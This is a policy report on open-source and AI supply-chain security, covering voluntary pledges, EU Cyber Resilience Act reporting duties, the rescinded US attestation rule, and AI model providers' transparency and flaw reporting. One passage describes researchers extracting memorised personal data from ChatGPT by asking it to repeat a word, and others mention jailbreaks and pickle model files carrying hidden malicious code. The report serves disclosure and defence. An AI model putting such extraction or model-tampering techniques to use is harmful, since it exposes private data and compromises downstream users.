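The 2022 funding plan had clearer numbers. The Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) met US officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies on May 12 and released a ten-point plan (Linux Foundation, 2022). The plan called for spending more than $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged an initial sum of more than $30 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

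The companies had pledged about a fifth of the target. No company had promised the other $120 million, so if the organisers never raised it, the plan fell short without any company breaking a pledge.

Some of the ten points include numbers. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security* lists yearly code reviews by outside experts for "up to 200" of the most critical open-source components, and better security for the ten most critical build systems, package managers and distribution systems. "Up to 200" is a maximum, so the organisers could meet the pledge by reviewing five components a year.

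The May 2022 figures are pledges, so they don't show how much the six companies paid or what the money bought. To check that, an outsider would need accounts that list each company's payments and the spending on each of the ten points. If the six had paid $25 million between them, that total would not reveal which of them had fallen short. Companies also offered staff, which is even harder to check, since an engineer assigned to open-source security may have been doing the same work before.

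One of the plan's ten points was to increase the use of SBOMs. Maven Central received more SBOMs over the plan's two years, but nearly all releases there still lacked one. Any effect of the plan is also hard to separate from the effects of Log4Shell and the 2021 executive order.

In 2026, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* announced another industry pledge, a joint effort to fix flaws in critical open-source software now that AI finds them faster than maintainers can repair them. The participants include four of the six companies that pledged money in 2022 (Amazon, Ericsson, Google and Microsoft), as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. If they write fixes, they will take on work that AI-assisted finders have mostly left to maintainers. Fixes to open-source code are public, so the simplest test of Akrites would be to count how many of its fixes maintainers accept.

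### A number, a date and someone to check

Outsiders can check a pledge if it includes a number and a date, and if someone has the access and the responsibility to verify it. Snowflake's announcement about logins is a useful comparison because it was so specific.

| | Secure by Design pledge | 2022 funding plan | Snowflake's login rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | None for most goals | More than $30 million, from six companies together | All password-only logins |
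| Date | One year after signing | Two years for the plan as a whole | November 2025 |
| Who checks | Nobody. CISA does not verify | Only someone with the accounts | Any customer who tries to log in |

The funding plan was easier to check than the pledge as a whole, because an accountant could verify whether the $30 million arrived but not whether a company had made a good-faith effort.

Two of the pledge's promises are about as precise as Snowflake's. Signers agree to publish a disclosure policy within a year and to name the type of flaw in every one of their CVE records. CISA could have published a yearly table of signers' results on both without asking the companies for anything. Firmer wording elsewhere in the pledge would probably have put off some signers, but the table would not have required any new wording.

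### Does the case for voluntary standards hold up?

In *Securing the Open Frontier*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Neaher (2025) argues that voluntary standards suit open-source software better than regulation. Regulation needs somebody to hold liable, but many open-source developers are unpaid, and they could take their code elsewhere or stop if a rule demanded work they disliked.

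Neaher interviewed 14 experts between December 2024 and March 2025. None doubted that existing security standards were technically good. The difficulty was getting people to use them, and all 14 said volunteers were less likely to. Neaher therefore wants the US government to hire open-source experts and hold workshops, to pay large foundations to rewrite important software, and to offer a free database of standards.

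Neaher gave six options scores out of 15. Outreach to developers scored highest, with 13, and compulsory credentials for contributors scored lowest, with 5. The scores are Neaher's own judgments, based on the interviews. Neaher did not measure how many developers adopted a standard under any of the options.

Neaher's argument is convincing for volunteers, because an unpaid maintainer can easily leave, as Wellnhofer did with libxml2. The argument doesn't justify leaving CISA's signers to a voluntary pledge, because these companies sell products, employ lawyers and engineers, and would lose their income if they walked away. Neaher's paper is about open-source developers and does not claim otherwise.

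Both records support Neaher's view that the hard part is getting people to follow through. Hundreds of companies signed CISA's pledge, but far fewer reported on it. The industry's initial pledges in 2022 covered a fifth of the organisers' estimate of the cost. This suggests that Neaher is right to look for public money, although the evidence that paying maintainers makes software safer is still weak.

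CISA's record gives less support to Neaher's top recommendation, outreach, because outreach depends on the people who do it. Four interviewees praised CISA's work with open-source developers in 2024. The month after the last interview, two of the three leaders of the Secure by Design programme announced they were leaving, and the pledge lost most of its momentum. Officials can also neglect to enforce a law, but a company still has to consider that someone may enforce it later.

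Nobody seems to have published data that show whether either promise made software safer. The claim that pledges work therefore rests mainly on accounts by the companies most willing to talk about their progress. Companies that published nothing may still have done a lot, so the lack of data doesn't prove that pledges fail.

Software buyers can reduce some of this uncertainty. Bright Defense suggests asking each signer for its latest progress report, and asking which products the report covers and how the company measured the change. A small customer may get no answer, but a large one could refuse to buy without one, and the pledge would then no longer be voluntary for its suppliers.

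## What changes when the law requires cooperation?

Companies that sell software in the European Union have had to report attacks on their products since September 2026, and much broader duties start in December 2027. It is too early to tell whether these rules make software safer. In January 2026, by contrast, the White House stopped requiring US federal suppliers to attest that they develop software securely. There was little evidence on whether that requirement had worked. Neither set of rules binds unpaid volunteers, though both have worried some of them.

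### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Medical devices and cars have their own rules. The obligations of a person or organisation depend on their role.

| Role | Who has it | Duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Anyone who puts a product on the EU market under their own name, even if most of the code is free | Secure design, fixes, reports, a list of components | €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
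| Open-source steward | An organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
| Volunteer | Someone who publishes or contributes to free code without making money from it | None | None |

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, would probably count as a steward. A registry such as npm does not take on a seller's duties just by hosting packages.

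Whether a maintainer counts as a volunteer or a manufacturer depends on money. Company sponsorship and regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial. Selling technical support for more than it costs may, as may collecting donations beyond the project's costs in order to make a profit. Depierre, the maintainer who offers to become a supplier for a negotiated fee, could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties if a company accepted his offer. This matters because paying maintainers is one of the more promising ways to get more help from them.

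### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report severe incidents, such as a break-in that lets an attacker put malicious code into an update. The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that attackers are using a flaw in its router.

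1. **Early warning, within 24 hours.** By 9 a.m. on Tuesday the company reports the attack and lists the EU countries where it knows the router is available.
2. **Notification, within 72 hours.** By 9 a.m. on Thursday it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do to protect themselves.
3. **Final report, within 14 days of a fix or workaround.** If the company releases an update on March 15, it has until March 29 to describe the flaw's severity and impact, the update, and anything it knows about the attacker.

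For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the second step. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The company files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and passes some of the information to the authorities that enforce the Act, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* advises against delaying the early warning for a deep technical analysis.

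None of these deadlines limits how long the repair may take. If the router company needed until September to write a fix, its final report would be due two weeks after that. Project Zero's disclosure deadline has nearly the opposite effect, because a maker can say nothing for 90 days but then can't keep the details from being published.

The national team may delay forwarding a report in exceptional cases, for example while the company and the finder are still coordinating disclosure. In the podcast interview *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026), Thompson, a software executive, said a company may not want to tell the whole world about an attack until it has stopped it. The host, Josh Bressers, strongly objected to such delays. He argued that secrecy should end once attackers are using a flaw, because customers can use workarounds and look for signs of a break-in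 even without a fix. The exception is narrower than their exchange suggests, because it covers only what the authorities pass to one another. The company must still inform affected users, although the Act sets no deadline in hours for doing so.

The duty also gives governments early knowledge of unfixed flaws, which was the worry about China's reporting rule after Log4Shell. The EU's rule covers only flaws that attackers already exploit, so it gives governments less new information.

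If the router's flaw is in an open-source component, the company must tell the authorities within a day, but its duty to tell the upstream maintainer doesn't start until December 2027. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) expects companies to contact projects for help anyway.

### The first three months

No one seems to have published a count of the reports so far. ENISA's first report on trends and the European Commission's assessment of how well the platform works are both due by September 2028. Until ENISA or the Commission publishes figures, outsiders can't tell whether companies are reporting late or not at all.

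*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the first version of the platform as English-only, with no way for a company's software to submit reports. Somebody has to type each report into a web form, which Thompson said has 30 fields. A company that picks the wrong national team may have to start again.

People are also unsure what the duty covers. At a packed OpenSSF workshop in Prague, manufacturers, maintainers and foundations were still working out which flaws they had to report and how a manufacturer's responsibilities differ from a steward's (OpenSSF, 2026).

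This confusion is unsurprising, given how few people knew the Act well three months before the duty began. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an OpenSSF survey in which 66 percent of respondents, and 72 percent of those in the US and Canada, were "not familiar at all" or "only slightly familiar" with it. The headline slightly overstates the result, since the 66 percent includes people who were slightly familiar with the Act. The sample also mixed manufacturers with developers, and many of the developers have no duties under the Act.

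More worryingly, about 41 percent of organisations had not worked out whether the Act applied to them, and only 32 percent of manufacturers produced SBOMs for all their products. Among non-commercial developers, 61 percent were unsure of their status under the Act, so some volunteers may be worrying about duties they don't have.

### What starts in December 2027

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to do most of what CISA's pledge asked companies to attempt, and a good deal more.

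- **Check components.** A manufacturer must take due care that the components it uses don't make its product insecure, including free ones.
- **Help upstream.** A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maker or maintainer. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation.
- **Fix flaws.** It must do so "without delay", with free security updates, normally for at least five years.
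- **Tell the public.** It must publish information about fixed flaws and have a policy for coordinated disclosure.
- **List components.** It must draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies.

The duty to help upstream directly addresses the problem of unpaid fixes. A company that sells products containing the code can no longer keep the fixes it writes for that code private. The maintainer doesn't have to accept them, though, and the duty doesn't cover a bank or hospital that only uses the software.

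The SBOM duty doesn't guarantee that users will learn about a flawed component. PhotoShelf, the photo-album program in the earlier example, contains a flawed component called fast-zip. PhotoShelf's maker could leave fast-zip off the list and still comply, because it came in through another component. The maker also wouldn't have to show the list to the hospital, because the Act lets manufacturers decide whether users can see it. Authorities can ask for the list, and the Commission can still set a stricter format.

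In most cases the manufacturer assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. Authorities can demand the technical documents behind the declaration, buy products under a false identity to test them, and order a product off the market. How often they will use these powers is unknown, and it probably matters more than the size of the fines.

The new design rules will spread slowly. A product that reached the market before December 2027 is exempt unless its maker changes it substantially, and an ordinary security update doesn't count.

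From the same date, stewards must write a policy that encourages secure development. They must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software.

### The American rule that came and went

The US approach relied on the government's power as a customer. In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to get signed statements from the makers of software they used, attesting that the makers followed government guidance on secure development. A standard form for the statement came out in March 2024. If a maker could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product.

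OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, less than two years after the form appeared. Its director, Russell Vought, called the rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. OMB also objected that the rules kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware, as summarised in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*.

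Agencies may still use the form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM) on request. They must also keep a full inventory of their software, which the government lacked when Log4Shell was disclosed.

SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, disagreed that the form was much of a burden. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and it only had to state that it did. SAFECode mainly complained that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. The group liked having one standard, because a single attestation was valid for the whole government. If every agency now writes its own form, suppliers will spend time on paperwork instead of security.

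SAFECode's defence also suggests why the form may have achieved little. If careful companies already met the requirements, signing changed nothing for them. Any benefit had to come from less careful companies that improved in order to sign, or that lost government business because they couldn't. No public argument for or against the rule seems to include a count of either group.

OMB was therefore right that the rule was unproven, but that doesn't mean the rule had failed. Madalin Neag, an EU policy adviser at OpenSSF, goes further in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*. He writes that signed attestations "did not measurably improve security outcomes", but he gives no measurements. His claim that people used the form for open-source projects against its instructions is better supported. The Department of Energy's email to Stenberg, who had no contract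 with the department, fits that description.

The withdrawal could produce better evidence than the rule did, because some agencies may keep the form while others drop it. Researchers could then compare how quickly the two groups' suppliers fix flaws, though agencies that keep the form may also be more careful in other ways.

### Two narrower rules

CISA issued an order in September 2020 that gave federal civilian agencies 180 days to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws in their systems. The policy had to promise not to take legal action against people who looked for flaws in good faith. CISA said then that most agencies had no formal way to receive such reports. In 2021 it set up a shared reporting service, which had received more than 1,000 valid reports by the end of 2022. Agencies had fixed most of the reported flaws by then.

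That is a real change from a low starting point, but the order and the service came close together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Most of these flaws were also in agencies' own websites and systems, so the figures provide little evidence about whether a similar order would speed up fixes by the makers of software components.

The other rule, part of a law passed in December 2022, requires companies seeking US approval for a new connected medical device to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Since October 2023 the FDA has been able to turn away applications that don't include one.

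The FDA can enforce this by refusing submissions that lack an SBOM, much as Maven Central refuses unsigned packages. Nearly all newly approved devices should therefore have one, compared with about 2 percent of the Java packages released in 2024, for which publishing one was optional. However, hospitals keep devices for many years, and the older ones are exempt. The law also doesn't require makers to give the SBOM to hospitals, which need it when someone finds a flaw. A useful study would compare how quickly hospitals learned that a device contained a flawed component before and after the law took effect, since the number of SBOMs the FDA receives doesn't measure this.

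### Why require anything?

The EU's case for a law starts with buyers, who can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. A company that spends money on security may therefore gain no customers by it. A legal minimum requires its competitors to spend money too.

Under CISA's voluntary pledge, buyers could not tell which signers had improved. Laws and rules can also lose momentum, as the pledge did, and a single memo ended the American attestation rule. An EU regulation is harder to undo because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to change it.

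Critics reply that mandates produce paperwork instead of security, push work onto volunteers, and encourage companies to keep private copies of code instead of sharing fixes.

The same attack may have to be reported under several EU laws, including those on data protection and financial services. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns in *CRA reporting obligations* that these regimes "have not been aligned", so the thresholds and recipients differ. The people filling in the forms during an attack may be the ones who should be fixing the product. This is a fair complaint about overlapping rules but a weaker argument against reporting itself, because an early warning can help response teams in other countries protect their networks. A signed statement about development practices, by contrast, mostly helps an agency decide whom to blame.

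The Act exempts volunteers, but the companies that use their code will need information for their checks. A cautious compliance department may send questionnaires like the one MetLife sent to Stenberg. If 50 manufacturers find the same flaw in one component, all 50 have to report it to the same maintainer. The Act lets manufacturers check a component without contacting its maintainer, such as by looking at its history of security updates, searching public databases of flaws and running their own tests, but it is unclear whether companies will do so. The duty to share fixes should also make some reports more useful than the AI-assisted ones maintainers now receive, which often lack a working patch.

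A company that is legally responsible for every component in its products may prefer to use private copies, or forks, that it controls. The organisations in OpenSSF's survey already kept an average of 86 private forks and spent $258,000 in labour on them for each release. When a company repairs a flaw only in its own copy, everyone else who uses the component stays exposed. According to OpenSSF, some manufacturers hold back fixes because they don't want to reveal which components they use.

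OpenSSF expects companies to share fixes to save money, because they no longer have to reapply a fix at every release once the upstream project accepts it. That seems plausible for ordinary fixes. But companies had the same financial reason before the Act and still kept 86 forks on average, so cost alone has not been enough. The duty to share adds legal pressure from December 2027, though an authority will struggle to notice a fix that a company has kept to itself. The survey took place before that duty applied, so it can't show whether the Act makes the problem better or worse.

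### Should open-source projects vouch for themselves?

Article 25 of the Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Manufacturers could then use the results in their own checks. The dispute over the article is about how to help manufacturers check open-source components without burdening the people who write them.

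A working group hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organisation, wants the Commission to do this. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026), published in April, argues that maintainers could then answer the same questions once, in a standard form, instead of replying to every manufacturer that writes to them. It compares the duplicate requests to a "denial-of-service attack", in which an attacker floods a computer with traffic. Manufacturers would also have a recognised way to pay projects for security work. Attestations would come in several levels, the basic one would be free, and a project that declined would not count as non-compliant.

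Neag objects mainly to attestations that the projects or their stewards sign themselves.

1. A signed statement tends to end up in contracts, audits and legal disputes, whatever its authors intended. An attestation would start to look like the warranty that open-source licences exclude.
2. Maintainers don't control how a manufacturer uses their code, and foundations often don't control what the developers do. Neither can honestly vouch for the result.
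3. A product may have thousands of components, many by individuals with no foundation behind them. Manufacturers can't collect signatures from all of them.
4. If projects or foundations charge for attestations, the well-funded ones will look safe and the others will look suspect, regardless of their code.
5. An attestation describes one moment, and the code may have changed by the time a manufacturer uses it.

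He would rather have projects publish information that tools create automatically, such as SBOMs made during the build, security scores and cryptographic records of where a file came from. Manufacturers would then draw their own conclusions.

Both sides want manufacturers to remain responsible, participation to be voluntary and the information to come in a standard, reusable form. They disagree about whether an attestation would stay voluntary once large buyers began to prefer components that had one. Neag's worry that it would not is reasonable, since the American form spread to people it was never meant for. The Eclipse group's promise that nobody would hold a missing attestation against a project depends on how thousands of purchasing departments behave.

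The record on voluntary signing also suggests that free attestations would be rare. Where signing packages was optional, maintainers signed at most 2.5 percent of what they published. At that rate, a manufacturer would find attestations for about 30 of the 1,180 open-source components in the average commercial codebase in Black Duck's data, and would have to check the rest itself. Paying maintainers might raise the number, since those paid by Tidelift completed the security tasks they were paid for. Payment is therefore an important part of the Eclipse group's plan, and it is the part Neag distrusts most.

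The Act leaves room for a compromise, because users, manufacturers and public bodies may also start or pay for an assessment without the maintainer signing anything. A company that depends on libxml2 could hire an auditor and publish the result for every other user. This would answer Neag's first two objections and part of the fourth, though the result would still go out of date. It would also bring back the free-rider problem, because competitors would benefit from an audit they hadn't paid for. Public money could solve that, but in April the details of any programme were still unknown.

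## How have AI model providers treated the developers who build on them?

AI model providers usually publish the basics that developers need, such as change logs and terms of use, but most disclose little about how they train and test their models. The average score on the main index of their openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. By the end of 2024, companies that had made safety promises to the White House had published evidence for only about half of what they promised. Nearly all of this record dates from before the European Union could fine model providers for failing to inform developers.

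### From training data to a finished product

A foundation model is a large AI model that other companies adapt or build into their own products. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the supply chain into infrastructure (computing power, datasets and tools), models, and the applications that people use. One product can involve five parties.

1. **Data suppliers.** Websites, publishers and paid workers provide text and images. Many website owners never agreed to be suppliers.
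2. **Model developer.** A company such as OpenAI, Google or Meta trains the model on the data and tests it.
3. **Hosting platform.** The developer or a cloud company runs the model and sells access to it, or a site such as Hugging Face offers the model's files for download.
4. **Fine-tuner.** Someone trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to sort customer complaints.
5. **Deploying company.** It builds a product around the model and sells or runs it.

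A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and products send it requests over the internet. Companies usually pay for this access under a contract, so the provider is a vendor and some of its help is not voluntary. The developer of a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. Downloadable models are closer to open-source code, since their licences usually promise no support.

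Products built on models also contain ordinary software. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps 13,486 packages for working with language models. More than 1,300 of them depend, directly or indirectly, on one library, transformers, so a flaw there could reach many products regardless of which model they use.

Developers who build on a model need the same five things as other downstream users, in a different form.

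| Need | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of reported flaws | The provider changes the model, and every product gets the change at once | The developer publishes a new version, and each company has to replace its copy |
| Notice of changes and retirements | Essential, because the provider can alter or withdraw the model while products are using it | Less urgent, because a downloaded copy stays the same |
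| Documentation of training and tests | Needed, because outsiders can't inspect the model | Needed for the training data, which the files don't reveal |
| Proof of origin | Assurance that the platform runs the version it names | A signature or attestation that shows who published the files |
| Continued support | The provider keeps the version running | Someone keeps correcting the version |

A hosted model has almost no upstream patch gap because developers don't have to install updates. But they can't refuse a change that breaks their product unless the provider keeps the old version available.

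### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, such as its data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time, and each company could then respond.

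| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 looks worse than it was. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and replaced 55 with new ones, often to stop awarding points for vague statements. They also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without these four companies, the average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the fall.

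Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the project, 30 percent of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

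Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. But the three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses. Including Amazon (39), the four business-focused companies averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more transparency because they take on the model's risks. Four companies are too few to prove this, and IBM raises their average a lot.

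The scores also partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers wrote reports for the other six using public information, and those six scored about half as much on average. Companies can disclose new facts in their own reports, so a low score may mean that a company declined to write one.

### What developers can find out about a model

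Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that has already seen the questions may do much worse on a customer's new ones.

Companies published less about risks. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

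Training data is the least documented subject. On average, companies earned 15 percent of the points for describing the size and make-up of their data or giving outsiders access to it, and eight companies earned none. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which give companies a reason to keep quiet. Yet IBM earned all 34 points for documenting how it made its model. IBM put the total cost of a model in its Granite series at $10 million, so it probably had fewer commercial secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google.

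Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged only 30 points in the transparency index.

Companies disclosed more about protecting products from misuse. They earned 75 percent of the points for safeguards in use, which include built-in or recommended defences for outside developers. Companies seem most open where disclosure helps sell the model or limits their liability.

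Buyers therefore have to rely on other evidence. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations who found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust. Their teams often relied on agreements with the provider and internal checks. Data location and legal approval also influenced the choice.

### Changes, retirements and support

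A change that seems small to the provider can break a developer's product. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same programming tasks. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which a reader would hardly have noticed but which would have broken a product that ran the answers automatically. Developers could avoid the change for a while by requesting the March version by its date.

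All 13 companies in the 2025 index published a change log. Only seven disclosed a protocol for versions and retirements, and Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not. A protocol is more useful for planning because it can specify how long the version developers built on will remain available, while a change log may record a change only after it has happened.

The index records only whether a protocol exists, so a company that gives a week's notice could earn the same point as one that gives a year's notice. Nobody seems to have counted how often providers keep to the retirement dates they announce, or how many products have broken after a change.

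Evidence on continued support is even thinner. When a provider retires a hosted model, its customers have to make a costly move, but they can't miss the change. The developer of a downloadable model can stop correcting it, and existing copies keep working with whatever flaws they have. Nine of the 13 companies published a roadmap of upcoming models, features or products, which helps customers plan a move but doesn't commit the company to maintaining an old version.

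### When an outsider reports a flaw

Flaws in a model are often harder to repair than flaws in code. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it output passages memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published after 90 days, the same period that Project Zero allowed. A provider can block requests to repeat a word, but the researchers warned that the memorised text would remain in the model and that other requests could still extract it.

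The same flaw can also affect models from several providers, as is often the case with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. If the finder tells only one provider, the others don't hear about the flaw, and neither do the developers who use their models.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) concludes that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind flaw reporting in software security, and proposes three changes.

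- Finders would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing, so that companies can reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- Providers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it may affect, much as CERT/CC does for software.

Legal protection matters because testing a model for flaws can break the provider's terms of use. A researcher who expects to lose an account or be sued may decide not to look for flaws, or not to report them. A standard form would do little to limit the number of reports, however, and the curl project's experience suggests that an open invitation could bring in more than staff can check.

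*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws. It checked whether each company had a reward scheme for such reports and whether the scheme covered AI systems. The companies earned 11 of the 32 possible points (34.4 percent), and eight earned none.

The 2025 index has a broader set of indicators on monitoring after release, including bug bounties, disclosure policies and legal protection for researchers.

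| Share of monitoring points earned | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM |
| 71–86% | Writer, AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 43–57% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral |
| 29% | Meta |
| 0% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

These figures show whether a company invites reports, but neither study measured how long repairs take. Model providers also seem to have no equivalent of Project Zero's tracker, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's detailed bounty terms lead to faster fixes than the less complete terms Anthropic had published.

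### Did AI companies keep their promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing, information sharing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically earned points for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, which inflated the average. Without that commitment, the average was about 47 percent.

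A company that missed a point may still have kept that commitment in private, since only one of the eight required companies to publish anything. The wording was also vague. Meta, for example, earned the point for working on "protecting children" by partnering with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. As with CISA's software pledge, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies complied.

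Specific requests from named researchers seem to have worked better than general promises. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, which covered a group that only partly overlaps with the signatories, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. Companies also clarified or added information on an average of 19 indicators after seeing their first scores, which raised the final scores by almost 10 points.

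Companies have also set their own rules in frontier safety frameworks, which state what they will do if a model develops dangerous abilities. Stelling (2025) calculated in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company copying the best practice of every rival would score 51 percent, almost triple the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting what their rivals already do.

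Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but the changes are in the companies' own documents. Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C) had the best grades in the index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

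A company might defend such a change by arguing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals overtake it, but that was equally true when the companies made the pledges. Developers who chose a provider partly for its safety promises had no contract requiring the provider to keep them.

### Flagged models in other people's software

Proof of origin matters most for downloadable models, because anyone can upload one. Signing is very rare on Hugging Face, and only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which other models theirs came from. The practitioners in the report by Rahman and colleagues discussed treating models and datasets like software components, with records of the training data's origin and attestations for each training step.

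A model file can be dangerous to open. Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle, and an attacker can hide malicious code in a pickle file that runs when someone loads it. A newer format, SafeTensors, avoids this risk.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026. Some contained unsafe files, and others had hidden changes that could alter their answers.

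| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 projects |
| Packages from GitHub projects | 68 | 185 packages |
| New models fine-tuned from them | 136 | 419 models |
| Public applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications on Hugging Face. Activepieces, an automation tool, used it in a plugin and published the result as ready-to-run software images. Others fine-tuned the model into 24 new ones, only four of which had moved to the safer format.

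The figure of 5,040 projects overstates the danger. After excluding test files and anything not written in Python, Nguyen and colleagues had 817 projects left to examine. The flagged model with the most mentions was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing. A scanner's flag also doesn't prove that anyone planned an attack. The flagged models include YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model from Ultralytics.

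Most of the unsafe files probably came from people who adapted a model rather than from the original developers. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent model, and the database had flagged the parent in only 57 of those cases, although the scanner may have missed some unsafe parents.

The companies and programmers who used the flagged models took few precautions. Nguyen and colleagues found 195 recurring patterns in the code around the models, and none included a check of where the model came from or a step to make it safe. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's publisher run code on their computer. Developers may have scanned the files before writing their programs, but the study could not detect that.

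The database's public warnings were attached to the models' pages. A developer who wrote a model's name into a program two years ago has little reason to revisit its page. Like users of Log4j, these developers needed someone to tell them that a component they already used was unsafe.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has placed duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" (roughly, foundation models). Two of these duties matter most to downstream developers.

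- **Documentation for developers.** Providers must give companies that plan to build the model into an AI system enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers must keep the information up to date.
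- **A public summary of the training data.** Providers must follow a template from the EU's AI Office.

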